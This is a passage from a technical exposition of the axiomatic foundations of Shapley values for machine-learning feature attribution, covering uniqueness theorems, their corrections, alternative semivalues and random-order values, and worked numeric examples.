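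The uniqueness theorem needs all four axioms. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that dropping the symmetry, null player or additivity axiom allows other rules. Dropping efficiency does too. Each rule below satisfies three of the axioms and breaks the fourth.

| Rule | Scores in the running example | Axiom it breaks |
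|---|---|---|
| Plain average of a feature's marginal contributions to all coalitions (the Banzhaf value) | 9, 6, 3 | Efficiency |
| Marginal contributions in the single order 1, 2, 3 | 6, 3, 12 | Symmetry |
| Equal shares for all features | 7, 7, 7 | Null player |
| Equal shares for all features that are not null players | 7, 7, 7 | Linearity |

Some of the failures appear only in other games. For the model 6·x1 alone, equal shares for all would give 2 units to each of the two features that the model doesn't use. The last rule avoids that, but applying it to the three terms separately gives the scores in the earlier table, which sum to 10, 7 and 4 instead of 7, 7 and 7.

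### Young's theorem

The economist H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that a single condition, strong monotonicity, can replace linearity and the null player axiom. Strong monotonicity requires φ_i(v) to be at least φ_i(w) whenever feature i's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in game v as in game w. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity.

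If a feature has the same marginal contributions in two games, the condition applies in both directions, so its two scores must be equal. A feature's score therefore depends only on its own marginal contributions. The null player axiom follows, because a null player has the same marginal contributions as it would in a game that is worth zero throughout. In that game all features are interchangeable and share a total of zero, so each scores zero.

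The running example shows how this determines the scores without adding games together. Feature 3 has the same marginal contributions in the full model as in 12·x1·x2·x3 alone, where symmetry and efficiency give it 4. Deleting the term 3·x2 doesn't change feature 1's marginal contributions, so its score stays the same. In the remaining model, 6·x1 + 12·x1·x2·x3, features 2 and 3 each have the same marginal contributions as in the product alone, so they get 4 each. The total is 18, which leaves 10 for feature 1. Deleting 6·x1 instead gives feature 2 a score of 15 − 8 = 7.

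The general proof is by induction on the number of nonzero dividends. If some term does not include feature i, deleting that term leaves i's marginal contributions unchanged, so i's score is the same as in a game with fewer terms, where it is already determined by induction. Features that belong to every term are interchangeable, so they split the rest of the total equally.

Young's version is somewhat easier to justify, because "a feature that adds more should not score less" is easier to defend than a rule about sums of games. But both lists of axioms lead to the same linear rule, so anyone who rejects linearity also has to reject one of Young's conditions. Strong monotonicity is also more demanding than it first appears. If the coefficient of x1 in the running example rose from 6 to 6,000, feature 3 would still score 4. Someone who wanted to divide the interaction in proportion to the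 features' separate effects would not accept that.

### Lundberg and Lee's theorem and its correction

Lundberg and Lee adapted Young's theorem as the first theorem of their 2017 paper. They claimed that only one additive approximation satisfies local accuracy, consistency and missingness. Local accuracy is efficiency, with the output for the empty coalition as the approximation's constant term. Consistency is strong monotonicity, applied to two models instead of two games. Missingness requires a score of zero for any feature that is absent from the case being explained, so it adds no constraint when every feature is present. They left out symmetry because they believed that consistency implied it.

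Aaron Fisher shows in *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* that many rules other than Shapley values have the same properties. For example, a rule can fix any single order of the features and give each feature its marginal contribution in that order. These contributions add up to the difference between the values of the full and empty coalitions, so local accuracy holds. Consistency holds because each feature's score is one of its marginal contributions, so the score can't fall if none of those contributions falls.

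With the order 1, 2, 3, the scores in the running example are 6, 3 and 12, which sum to 21. If the coefficient of the product rises from 12 to 20, the scores become 6, 3 and 20, so no feature's score falls. The rule violates only symmetry. In the model 12·x1·x2·x3, the three features are interchangeable, but their scores are 0, 0 and 12.

Averaging the scores from different orders preserves both properties, for any fixed nonnegative weights that sum to 1. For example, giving half the weight to the order 1, 2, 3 and half to 3, 2, 1 produces scores of 12, 3 and 6. The Shapley value gives every order equal weight.

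Fisher leaves open whether every solution is a weighting of the orders. A counterexample with two features shows that some are not. Each feature has two marginal contributions, one for joining first and one for joining second. Suppose a rule gives feature 1 the larger of its two contributions and feature 2 the smaller of its two. These are the contributions in the order 2, 1 when the features reinforce each other, and in the order 1, 2 when they overlap, so the scores always add up to the total. The rule is consistent because if neither of a feature's contributions falls, neither the larger nor the smaller of the two can fall. But no fixed weighting gives these scores, because the order that produces them changes with the game.

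The slip was in a proof in Lundberg and Lee's supplement, at a step that holds only if the names of the features cannot affect the explanation. Fisher argues that the names can reasonably matter when an analyst knows something about the features. For example, a doctor who suspects a broken arm nearly always examines it before ordering an x-ray. The examination can change the doctor's estimate a lot if it comes first, but hardly at all if it comes after the x-ray. The Shapley value weights both orders equally, so it understates how much examinations contribute in practice.

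In a second example, an analyst's estimate that a health worker has COVID-19 rises from 0.10 to 0.98 after three facts: no dry cough, a fever, and a positive swab. The fever adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.03 if it comes straight after the swab. Its Shapley value is about 0.072. If the swab always came last, the fever's score would be 0.10 and the score for no dry cough would be −0.05 instead of −0.033.

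Game theory can justify ignoring the order in which players join because the cost of recruiting a player can be deducted from the winnings, whereas the cost of an x-ray can't be deducted from a probability. Fisher accepts equal weights as a reasonable default for tasks such as debugging, where the analyst wants to look at the model in several ways. This is a much weaker claim than uniqueness. Without symmetry, the axioms do not select the Shapley value, and equal weights have to be justified by how the explanation will be used.

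*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis by van Batenburg (2025), gives the full proof that the 2017 paper lacked. Its counterexample again adds the features in a single order. The model has two interchangeable features and outputs 0 with neither, 1 with either one alone and 3 with both. Using a single order assigns the features 2 and 1, but symmetry requires 1.5 each.

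Van Batenburg also found that restoring symmetry in the obvious way creates a contradiction when a feature is missing. Suppose feature 1 is present and feature 2 is missing, and the model would treat them alike. Missingness gives feature 2 a score of zero, and symmetry then gives feature 1 zero too, so the scores can't add up to the prediction. The repaired theorem applies symmetry and consistency only among the features that are present. Together with local accuracy and missingness, these restricted conditions single out the Shapley value.

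The formula printed in 2017 also contained an error. In another of van Batenburg's examples, two of three features are present and the output is 2. The printed formula gives each of those two features a score of 1/2, so the scores add up to 1 instead of 2. The corrected weights give each feature a score of 1. Fisher describes the error as a small typo that Lundberg and Lee list in their errata.

The repaired proof converts each model into a game, applies Young's theorem, and converts the result back into a statement about models. The last step requires every coalition to correspond to a different input of the model. With a fixed baseline, this fails whenever the case being explained has the same value as the baseline on some feature. The failure matters little in practice, because an analyst can apply Young's theorem directly to the game. Still, the theorem is about a rule for a whole class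 of games, and that class must contain enough games for the comparisons in the proof.

### What it means to add two models

Kumar and colleagues object that the sum of two games has no clear meaning in model explanation, and they quote a game theory textbook that calls additivity "not nearly so innocent" as the other axioms. In Shapley's setting, two games could be two ventures with the same partners, but a bank that scores loan applicants with one model has no second model to add.

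Engineers do build some models by adding or averaging others. A boosted ensemble adds up the outputs of hundreds of decision trees, and a random forest averages them. With additivity, the scores for an ensemble are the sums or averages of the scores for its trees. For a single neural network with no such parts, additivity constrains how the rule would treat models that nobody has built.

Additivity also rules out some bad scores. Kumar and colleagues consider a rule that gives equal shares to all features that are not null players. For the linear model 6·x1 + 3·x2, this rule gives each feature 4.5, although x1 has twice the effect of x2. They conclude that additivity seems necessary for the scores to be informative about additive models.

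Their main complaint is about models that are not additive. If a model is a product of independent features that each average zero, leaving out any feature makes the expected output zero. The value function is therefore zero for every coalition except the full one, and all features get equal scores whatever their values are. At the input (10, 1, 0.1), the product of three such features is 1, and each gets 1/3. A user can't tell from these scores which change would move the prediction most, although adding 1 to the first feature would raise the output by 0.1 and adding 1 to the third would raise it by 10.

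In this example, efficiency and symmetry force the equal split even without additivity, because the game is a multiple of a single unanimity game. The scores are equal because the three features are equally indispensable to the product. That is a fact about the model, though it may not be what the user wanted to know.

### Whether scores need to add up to the prediction

A firm dividing its profits needs efficiency because it has to pay out exactly what it earned. Nobody receives a share of a prediction, so efficiency needs a different justification there. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) justifies it on grounds of interpretation, because efficiency ties the scores to the quantity that the analyst set out to explain. The Banzhaf scores of 9, 6 and 3 are informative about averages, but they violate efficiency because they sum to 18 and the output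 is 21.

Efficient scores explain a contrast, such as why the output is 21 and not 0. Kumar and colleagues accept that people usually want explanations of this form, but they worry that the contrast may be artificial, because the marginal and conditional versions compare the prediction with an average output that may never occur. In the example of the two identical coins, the output is always 0 or 1, but the average is 0.5. A fixed baseline avoids this problem because its output comes from an actual input.

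They also draw on an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton in which dividing the credit at all seems wrong. A beetle's wings grow long at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. If a long-winged beetle has both, the temperature is necessary but neither mutation is, so people prefer the temperature as the explanation. They argue that an additive split conflicts with that preference.

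Kumar and colleagues don't specify a game, but a natural one is worth 1 when the temperature and at least one mutation are present, and 0 otherwise. The temperature then completes the effect in four of the six orders and each mutation in one, so the scores are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. This ranking matches Lipton's preference. The scores themselves are harder to interpret, because a user who sees 1/6 cannot tell whether the mutation could be replaced by the other one or is a small separate cause. Reducing the game's eight values to three loses this information, and no choice of three numbers would preserve it in every game.

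Efficiency is the wrong condition for a question such as "what happens if this feature goes back to its baseline?" In the running example, the answers are drops of 18, 15 and 12, and shrinking them to sum to 21 would be a mistake.

### Symmetry and causal order

The symmetry axiom applies to features that are interchangeable in the game, even when they are not in the world. In the conditional version of the running example, feature 3 is an exact copy of feature 1, and both score 3.5. If feature 1 causes feature 3, an analyst may want to give feature 1 the credit for both.

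Asymmetric Shapley values leave out the orders that put an effect before its cause. If feature 1 causes feature 3, three of the six orders remain, and weighting them equally gives scores of 7, 6.5 and 0. If feature 3 were the cause, the scores would be 0, 6.5 and 7 for the same model and data. Kumar and colleagues count this sensitivity to prior knowledge as a significant limitation. It is a limitation for anyone who lacks that knowledge, but symmetric scores don't remove the need for it, because they split the credit the same way whichever feature is the cause.

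Conditional scores depend on which features are on the list, as in the two-coin example, and a causal order only partly solves this problem. Without feature 3, features 1 and 2 score 7.5 and 6. When feature 3, a copy of feature 1, is included, the two copies score a total of 7 and feature 2 rises to 6.5. Kumar and colleagues note that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could therefore disagree.

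They add that asymmetric values fix this, because a redundant effect of another feature gets zero and leaves the other scores unchanged. The redundant feature does get zero, but whether the other scores stay the same depends on how the permitted orders are weighted. With equal weights on the three permitted orders, feature 2 still has 6.5, because it now comes before feature 1 in only one of them. To get back to 7.5 and 6, the analyst would have to give the order 2, 1, 3 half of the total weight. A list of causes rules out some orders but doesn't determine the weights of the rest, so an analyst who gives up symmetry also needs a way to set those weights.

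### When the model's output is random

The axioms assume that v(S) is a single number. A large language model usually draws each word of its answer at random from a distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *llmSHAP*, by Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), examines which axioms still hold when the answers vary. In their experiments, the features are a patient's symptoms. The program asks the model for a diagnosis from some of the symptoms, and the coalition's value is the similarity between that answer and the model's answer from all the symptoms.

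Efficiency can fail if the program queries the model again each time the formula uses a coalition's value. The value of a coalition such as {1} appears with a plus sign in its members' scores and a minus sign in the other features' scores, and these terms cancel only if the value is the same every time. In the running example, suppose the model returned 6 for {1} when the program scored feature 1, but 7 when it scored features 2 and 3. The scores would sum to 20⅔ instead of 21.

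Naudot and colleagues list symmetry and the null player as satisfied even with fresh draws, but only in a conditional sense. A symptom scores zero if every value measured with it equals the value measured without it. That will seldom happen with random answers, because the individual draws differ, so even a symptom that has no effect on the distribution of answers will usually get a nonzero score. The guarantee is therefore of little use to someone who wants irrelevant symptoms to score zero.

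They propose querying each coalition once, storing the result and reusing it. The stored values form an ordinary game, so all three axioms hold exactly. However, they warn that users may then think the model is less random than it is. Another run would store different values and produce different scores, which would satisfy the axioms equally well.

Averaging several draws per coalition makes the scores more stable, but Naudot and colleagues note that it doesn't restore efficiency if the program makes new draws each time. An analyst can combine the two remedies by storing one average for each coalition. The natural target is then the game in which v(S) is the expected value over all possible answers. Because that value is fixed, the axioms hold for this game, and the randomness becomes estimation error. The paper doesn't consider linearity because it never combines games. This omission matters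 for uniqueness, since the other three axioms also allow equal shares among the features that are not null players.

### Fewer axioms, or different ones

Several recent papers abandon the axioms as a justification for the Shapley value. Il Idrissi and colleagues argue that the axioms govern only the step from coalition values to scores, and so can't correct a badly chosen value function. They would keep the efficiency axiom and let the analyst choose the rest.

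Users can choose from two families of rules that both include the Shapley value. The Weber set contains the rules that average over orders with any fixed weights, and equal weights give the Shapley value. The Harsanyi set contains the rules that divide each dividend among the members of its coalition in any fixed proportions, and equal shares give the Shapley value. Someone who thinks that feature 3 in the running example only amplifies the other two could split the 12 units between features 1 and 2, for scores of 12, 9 and 0.

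The proposal gives up less than the slogan implies. Efficiency alone would allow a rule that assigns the whole output to the first feature on the list, but the two families exclude that rule. As long as the weights do not change from game to game, every member of either family also satisfies linearity and the null player axiom. The proposal mostly amounts to dropping symmetry, and the analyst has to defend the weights, as with Fisher's weighted orders.

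They also praise a proportional rule for dividing a model's variance, which goes further by letting the division depend on the game. In their example, the model is f = X1 + X2, and it ignores a third feature that has a correlation of ρ with X1. The Shapley values of the variance for the three features are 0.5·(1 − ρ²/2), 0.5 and ρ²/4, while the proportional rule gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0. With ρ = 0.8, the Shapley value gives the ignored feature 16 per cent of the variance. This favours the proportional rule only for someone who wants ignored features to score zero, which is the point on which the marginal and conditional camps disagreed.

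Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, also reject efficiency. They consider scoring rules for smooth models, where the rules satisfy efficiency relative to a baseline, linearity, and a zero score for any input the model ignores. They prove that every such rule equals the gradient method plus a remainder. The gradient method multiplies the slope of the output in each feature by that feature's distance from the baseline. If small changes in the model also produce only small changes in the scores, the remainder is small whenever the model is close to linear. They infer that known faults of the gradient method, such as a tendency to pick out edges in images, may carry over to every method that satisfies these axioms.

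The theorem explains why methods give similar scores for nearly linear models, but it constrains the scores much less when a model has strong interactions. In the running example, the slopes at (1, 1, 1) give scores of 18, 15 and 12, while the Shapley values are 10, 7 and 4. The remainder is −8 for every feature, which is twice the size of feature 3's Shapley value.

Their alternative keeps linearity and starts from models that output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. The analyst decides how to score these models, and linearity extends the scores to every continuous model, since sums of box models can approximate any of them. Different box scores lead to different existing methods, so the choice of method now depends on the box scores rather than the axioms. In their two-feature example, each feature's score is the average output when that feature keeps its value and the other varies evenly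 between 0 and 1. For f = 6·x1 at (1, 1), the first feature scores 6 and the second scores 3, although the model ignores the second. Most users would regard a score of 0 for an ignored feature as a basic requirement.

A different list of axioms can single out a different rule. In *ESENSC*, Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues (2026) average what each feature adds to the empty coalition and what it adds when it joins last, then divide the remainder equally among the features for which at least one of these numbers is nonzero. For n features, the rule needs at most 2n + 2 coalition values instead of 2^n. It is the only rule that satisfies their five axioms, except when there are three features, where the Shapley value also satisfies them. The axioms include efficiency, the null player axiom and a limit on how many coalition values a rule may use.

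For the running example the rule gives 10, 7 and 4, the same as the Shapley value. The two differ if we add a fourth feature that raises the output by exactly 1 in every coalition. The total is now 22, and the averages are 12, 9, 6 and 1, which add up to 28, or 6 too much. Subtracting 1.5 from each gives scores of 10.5, 7.5, 4.5 and −0.5, so the new feature's score is negative even though it always raises the output. Some failure of this kind is unavoidable, because by Young's theorem any efficient and symmetric rule that differs from the Shapley value must break strong monotonicity in some game. Whether the reduced computation justifies this failure depends on how often such games arise. Hiraki and colleagues report close agreement with exact Shapley values on the tabular prediction tasks they tried.

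## The Shapley value as an expected marginal contribution

The random-order formula gives the Shapley value a meaning that doesn't depend on the axioms, which alone don't make clear what a score measures. A score of 4 means that the feature adds 4 on average when the features join in a uniformly random order. The model and the case being explained stay fixed, so only the imagined order of joining is random. Anyone who interprets the scores this way needs a reason to treat every order as equally likely.

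### Three ways to draw the same coalition

What feature i adds depends on an order only through the set of features that come before i. Three procedures for drawing this set give every coalition the same probability:

- Shuffle all n features and take those that come before i.
- Draw a size s from 0, 1, …, n − 1 with equal chances, then draw one of the coalitions of that size from the other features, again with equal chances.
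- Draw a coalition S directly, with probability |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!.

The first section derived these factorial weights from the shuffle. The second procedure leads to them as well. There are (n − 1)! / (s! (n − 1 − s)!) coalitions of size s that leave out i, so each has a probability of 1/n times s! (n − 1 − s)! / (n − 1)!, which equals s! (n − s − 1)! / n!. For three features, the probabilities from the point of view of feature 1 are:

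| Coalition before feature 1 | Shuffle | Size, then coalition | Factorial weight | Feature 1 adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 2 of 6 orders | 1/3 · 1 | 0!·2!/3! = 1/3 | 6 |
| {2} | 1 of 6 orders | 1/3 · 1/2 | 1!·1!/3! = 1/6 | 6 |
| {3} | 1 of 6 orders | 1/3 · 1/2 | 1!·1!/3! = 1/6 | 6 |
| {2, 3} | 2 of 6 orders | 1/3 · 1 | 2!·0!/3! = 1/3 | 18 |

The expected contribution is 6·(2/3) + 18·(1/3) = 10.

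*Value Theory Without Efficiency* (Dubey, Neyman and Weber, 1979) gives a fourth description, which makes it easier to compare the Shapley value with its alternatives. Each feature arrives at its own random time, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If feature i arrives at time t, each of the other features has already arrived with probability t, independently of the rest. In the running example, feature 1 adds 6, plus 12 if features 2 and 3 have both arrived, so it adds 6 + 12t² on average if it arrives at time t. Likewise, feature 2 adds 3 + 12t² and feature 3 adds 12t². Since t² averages 1/3 over the interval, the scores are 10, 7 and 4.

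### The Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value weights all coalitions of the other features equally. This is equivalent to including each of those features independently with probability t = 1/2, instead of letting t vary. The scores in the running example are then 6 + 3, 3 + 3 and 0 + 3, which add up to 18 instead of 21.

The missing 3 units come from the three-way interaction, which is worth 12 units. Each feature completes it only when both of the others are present, which has probability 1/4, so each feature gets 3 units and the three together get 9. Main effects and two-way interactions lose nothing, but beyond that the loss grows quickly with the number of features in the interaction. In a product of ten features, each feature would get 1/512 of the product under the Banzhaf value and 1/10 under the Shapley value, so the ten Banzhaf scores together would account for only about 2 per cent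 of the output.

The measure comes from the study of voting. Gevaert and Saeys (2024) explain in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* that it gives the probability that a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Instead of efficiency, it has a property called 2-efficiency, which means that if an analyst merges two features into one that is present only when both are, the merged feature's score equals the sum of their separate scores. No other symmetric rule in the families described below has this property.

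Merging features 2 and 3 in the running example shows the difference. The merged feature adds 3 when it joins first and 15 when it joins second, so it scores 9 under either rule. Separately, the two features had Banzhaf scores of 6 and 3, which also sum to 9, but Shapley scores of 7 and 4, which sum to 11. This could matter when a dataset stores location as latitude and longitude, since the Shapley credit for location can depend on whether the analyst counts it as one feature or two. Under the Banzhaf value, merging preserves only the pair's total, and feature 1's score still changes from 9 to 12.

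### Probabilistic values, semivalues and random-order values

Weber (1988), in *Probabilistic values for games*, looked for ways to assess the prospects of individual players and traced what each of Shapley's axioms contributes. Gevaert and Saeys base their classification of scoring rules on Weber's.

The widest family is the probabilistic values. Each feature has its own probability distribution over the coalitions it might join, and its score is its expected marginal contribution under that distribution. A linear rule belongs to this family if it meets two further conditions. First, a feature that adds the same amount to every coalition must score that amount, which strengthens the null player axiom. Second, if adding features never lowers the output, no feature may have a negative score. The rule at the end of the previous section, which gave −0.5 to a feature that always adds 1, fails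 both conditions.

Adding symmetry gives the semivalues, in which a coalition's probability depends only on its size. (Strictly, this requires that renaming the features does not affect the scores, which is slightly stronger than the symmetry axiom.) Adding efficiency instead of symmetry gives the random-order values, the Weber set of the previous section, in which a single distribution over orders determines every feature's distribution over coalitions.

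| Family | Axiom it gives up | Example | Scores in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic values | Efficiency and symmetry | Feature 1 joins first, but features 2 and 3 each join last | 6, 15, 12 |
| Semivalues | Efficiency | Banzhaf value | 9, 6, 3 |
| Random-order values | Symmetry | The single order 1, 2, 3 | 6, 3, 12 |
| Both a semivalue and a random-order value | None | Shapley value | 10, 7, 4 |

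Weber proved that a probabilistic value is efficient if and only if it is a random-order value. Random-order values are efficient because the contributions within any one order add up to the total. The first example in the table is not a random-order value because it has features 2 and 3 both join last, which no single order allows. The Banzhaf value is not one either. It has each of the three features join an empty coalition with probability 1/4, but these probabilities would have to add up to 1 because exactly one feature goes first in every order.

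Dubey and colleagues proved that any semivalue that applies consistently to feature sets of every size is an average over the arrival time t, under some probability distribution for t. If t is always 0, each feature joins the empty coalition and the scores are 6, 3 and 0. If t is always 1, each feature joins last and the scores are 18, 15 and 12. These two semivalues are the one-at-a-time tests from the first section. Occlusion applies the second test to images by blanking out part of an image and recording the drop in the output. Gevaert and Saeys list occlusion among the methods that fit the game-theoretic scheme with weights other than Shapley's.

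The arrival times also show why only one semivalue is efficient. In an interaction of k features, each member completes it when the other k − 1 are present, so its average share is the mean of t^(k−1). The k shares add up to the whole only if this mean is 1/k. The uniform distribution on [0, 1] is the only one for which this holds for every k.

Dubey and colleagues regarded efficiency as natural when the aim is a fair division, but not when the aim is to describe what someone can expect from a role in a game. On that view, scores that sum to 18 are a problem for a user who wants to divide the 21 units, but not for one who wants expected marginal contributions. A rule that serves both users has to draw one order and use it for every score, which leaves the question of how likely each order should be.

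### The value as a utility

Shapley's 1953 paper suggested that the value could represent what a game is worth to a player. Roth recalls in *The expected utility of playing a game* (2009) that this suggestion troubled him when he first taught a graduate course in game theory. He could explain which comparisons between utilities are meaningful, but not which comparisons between Shapley values are.

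A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is a scale that represents a person's preferences among risky prospects by their expected values. In *The Shapley Value as a von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility*, Roth (1977) treated positions in games, such as being player 3 in the running example, as the prospects. Roth showed that the Shapley value of a position equals its utility if and only if the person is neutral to both ordinary risk and strategic risk.

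Ordinary risk is the risk of a lottery. A person who is neutral to it is indifferent between tossing a coin to decide which of two games to play and playing one game whose coalition values are the averages of the two. Strategic risk comes from not knowing how the interaction with the other players will turn out. Suppose 12 units are available only if three players all take part. Someone who is neutral to strategic risk considers a place among the three worth a sure 4 units, and in general considers a place among r indispensable players worth 1/r of the prize.

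These two attitudes replace the axioms. Neutrality to ordinary risk makes the utility linear, so a game's utility is the sum of the utilities of its dividends. A person who is also neutral to strategic risk values a place in each dividend at an equal share. A person who would settle for a sure 3 units in the three-player game is averse to strategic risk. If that person values a place among r indispensable players at 1/2^(r−1) of the prize, the utilities are the Banzhaf values. Roth (1978), in *The Nash Solution and the Utility of Bargaining*, found that a person's attitude to strategic risk also determines the utility of bargaining games in which players can't make side payments.

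A feature has no preferences, so the utility would have to belong to someone else, such as a hospital deciding whether to buy a test without knowing which other results its doctors will have. The test's expected contribution matters to that decision if the game measures something the hospital wants, such as the reduction in prediction error that SAGE divides among features. If the game measures the prediction itself, a high score may only mean that the test raises a patient's estimated risk, which nobody wants for its own sake. Roth's theorem therefore supports the Shapley value for some global scores, if the decision-maker has the attitudes to risk that the theorem assumes, but gives little support to the usual explanation of a single prediction.

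### Are all orders equally likely?

Assuming that all orders are equally likely is slightly stronger than necessary. With four features, we could double the probability of the orders 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, 1, 4, 3 and never use 2, 1, 3, 4 or 1, 2, 4, 3. For each feature, every coalition would still make up exactly the features ahead of it as often as before, so the scores would stay the same in every game. Il Idrissi and colleagues state that only the uniform distribution gives the Shapley values, which is true for up to three features. The Shapley value does require each feature to be equally likely to take each position, and this requirement often looks wrong.

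Giving some orders more weight than others can change which feature ranks higher. For example, a physical examination normally precedes an X-ray. Suppose a doctor puts the chance of a fracture at 0.30 before seeing the patient, 0.70 after the examination alone, 0.95 after the X-ray alone and 0.96 after both. The examination adds 0.40 if it comes first and 0.01 if it comes second. Its Shapley value, which weights both orders equally, is 0.205, and the X-ray's is 0.455. If the examination comes first 95 per cent of the time, its expected contribution is about 0.38 and the X-ray's is about 0.28.

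Both rankings are valid. The second describes how much each step moves doctors' estimates in practice, which is useful for judging whether examinations are worth their time. A doctor who already has both results may care more about how far the estimate would fall without the examination, which is 0.01. The Shapley value of 0.205 describes a clinic that sends half of its patients for an X-ray before anyone has looked at the arm, so it measures neither of these quantities.

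Reweighting doesn't affect all features equally. In the COVID-19 example from the previous section, putting the nasal swab last raises the score for fever by nearly 40 per cent. The swab's score falls only from about 0.84 to 0.83, because the swab changes the estimate a lot wherever it comes in the order. *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* also suggests that the order could reflect how expensive each feature is to measure.

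### Asymmetric and priority-aware values

The asymmetric Shapley values of Frye, Rowat and Feige, published in 2020, are random-order values that take the order from causal knowledge instead of from practice. In an application to US census data, the order only required four demographic features to come before all the others.

Putting causes first can lower their scores. It favoured feature 1 in the previous section because feature 3 was a copy with nothing left to add. With the fixed baseline of zero, the features reinforce each other instead of overlapping, and the last one to join is credited with the 12 units. If feature 1, the cause, must come before feature 3, its effect, and the three remaining orders are equally likely, the scores of features 1, 2 and 3 change from 10, 7 and 4 to 6, 7 and 8. An analyst who adopts a causal order to give causes more credit should first check whether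 the features overlap or reinforce each other.

*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines rules about which feature must precede which with a positive weight for each feature. An order can be pictured as being filled from the back. At each step, the last free place goes to one of the remaining features that don't have to precede any other remaining feature, chosen with probability proportional to its weight. A feature with a larger weight therefore tends to join later.

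Even with equal weights, this procedure alone wouldn't make the permitted orders equally likely. If feature 1 must precede feature 3, it would produce the order 1, 3, 2 half of the time and the orders 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3 a quarter of the time each. Lee and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each order's probability by the number of candidates at every step and then rescaling, so that equal weights give each order a probability of 1/3.

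In the conditional version of the running example, equal weights give asymmetric scores of 7, 6.5 and 0. If the weight of feature 2 rises from 1 to 2, the order 2, 1, 3 becomes half as likely, and the scores become 6.5, 7 and 0. Features 1 and 2 swap places in the ranking, although the model, the data and the causal order are unchanged. Over all possible weights for feature 2, its score ranges from 4.5 to 7.5.

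Lee and colleagues use this in a method they call priority sweeping, in which they vary one feature's weight over a wide range and watch how its score changes. They applied it to census data with 12 features and a neural network that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. The scores for marital status and capital losses hardly changed. The scores for age, sex and race fell when those features joined later, while those for native country, relationship and occupation rose. One would expect this mixture if some features overlap with the rest and others reinforce them.

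They also replaced the coarse order with a more detailed one, in which education comes before occupation, for example, and the scores changed noticeably. Most changes to a single precedence rule moved the whole set of scores by less than 5 per cent, but a few rules mattered much more. These tests show which scores depend on the order, but they can't show which order is right. An AI system suggested some of the detailed rules.

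The case for a fixed order is stronger when the order is documented. Lee and colleagues also divided a classifier's accuracy among the suppliers of its training images, one of whom had only copied images from two others. The ordinary Shapley value gave this supplier too much credit, because the copies come before the originals in many orders. When copies had to follow their originals, the copier's value could be negative. Few features of a prediction model have an order this well documented.

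### Uniform orders as an expression of ignorance

A defender of the Shapley value can reply that most analysts know nothing about the order, and that a uniform distribution expresses this ignorance. Il Idrissi and colleagues note that the uniform distribution has the maximum entropy of all distributions over orders. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, so any other choice would favour some orders over others without a reason. An analyst who knows something about the order can add it as a constraint and pick the most spread-out distribution that satisfies it. On this account, the Shapley value is the right default, and asymmetric values are the right way to refine it when the analyst has such knowledge.

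One objection is that the features often have no order to be ignorant of. A doctor collects test results one after another, and an analyst may not know the order. But a credit-scoring model receives all its inputs at once, so there is no fact about whether income joined before age. Giving every order equal probability is then a decision to treat the features alike, which may be sensible but has to be justified as a form of the symmetry axiom, not by ignorance.

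The reply also assumes that ignorance means treating all orders as equally likely. An analyst who knows nothing about which other features are present could just as well treat all coalitions as equally likely, which is the maximum-entropy distribution over coalitions and gives the Banzhaf value. Ignorance alone is therefore not enough to choose between the scores 10, 7, 4 and 9, 6, 3. The reason to use orders is to make the scores add up to the total, so the argument still depends on the efficiency axiom.

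Even if we start from orders, we have to decide what counts as a feature. Suppose a dataset has features 1 and 2, and we don't know which comes first, so we give each order probability 1/2. We then add a column computed from feature 1 and require it to come after feature 1. If all permitted orders are equally likely, feature 2 now precedes feature 1 with probability 1/3. With eight such columns, the probability falls to 1/10. The distribution was meant to express ignorance about which feature comes first, but it now favors feature 1 even though we have learned nothing about the relation between the two features.

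## The single score with the smallest expected squared error

A feature's marginal contribution changes from one order to the next, so an analyst who has chosen a distribution over orders still has to summarise the contributions. The simplest squared-error argument for the Shapley value is that it is the mean of these contributions, and the mean has a smaller expected squared error than any other single number. The error is an attribution error, the gap between a feature's score and what the feature adds in one particular order.

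### The mean and the variance

Let D be the marginal contribution of feature i in a random order, with all orders equally likely, and let a be any number proposed as its score. The mean of D is the Shapley value φ. Since D − a = (D − φ) + (φ − a),

E[(D − a)²] = E[(D − φ)²] + 2·(φ − a)·E[D − φ] + (φ − a)².

The middle term is zero because D − φ averages to zero. The first term is the variance of D, so

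E[(D − a)²] = Var(D) + (a − φ)².

The variance does not depend on a, and the last term is zero only when a = φ. The Shapley value is therefore the best score, and its expected squared error is the variance.

In the running example, feature 3 adds 12 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise, so its mean contribution is 4. A score of 4 has an expected squared error of (1/3)·8² + (2/3)·4² = 32, compared with 48 for a score of 0 and 96 for a score of 12. The mean contributions of features 1 and 2 also have an expected squared error of 32, because each feature adds 12 more when it joins last than when it joins earlier.

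This is a property of means in general. *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (Faigle and Grabisch, 2016) states it for games, with any probability distribution over coalitions, and calls it "a well-known fact in statistics". For example, when all coalitions of the other features are equally likely, the best score for feature 3 is its Banzhaf score of 3, with an expected squared error of 27.

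The Banzhaf value's error of 27, compared with 32, doesn't make it the better score, because the two errors are averages over different distributions. By that comparison, a single fixed order would be better still, since its error is zero for every feature. The squared-error argument identifies the best score only after a distribution has been chosen on other grounds.

### Why the separate scores add up

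Each score minimizes its own expected squared error, with no condition on the sum of the scores. The scores 10, 7 and 4 still add up to 21 because the contributions add up to 21 in every order.

Each order can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are the three contributions. The six orders give the points (6, 3, 12), (6, 15, 0) and (18, 3, 0), twice each. These points all lie on the plane where the coordinates sum to 21, so their centre of gravity, (10, 7, 4), does too. *The Price of Opportunity Fairness in Matroid Allocation Problems* (2024) describes the Shapley value of an allocation problem in the same way, and notes that a point shared by several orders must be counted once for each.

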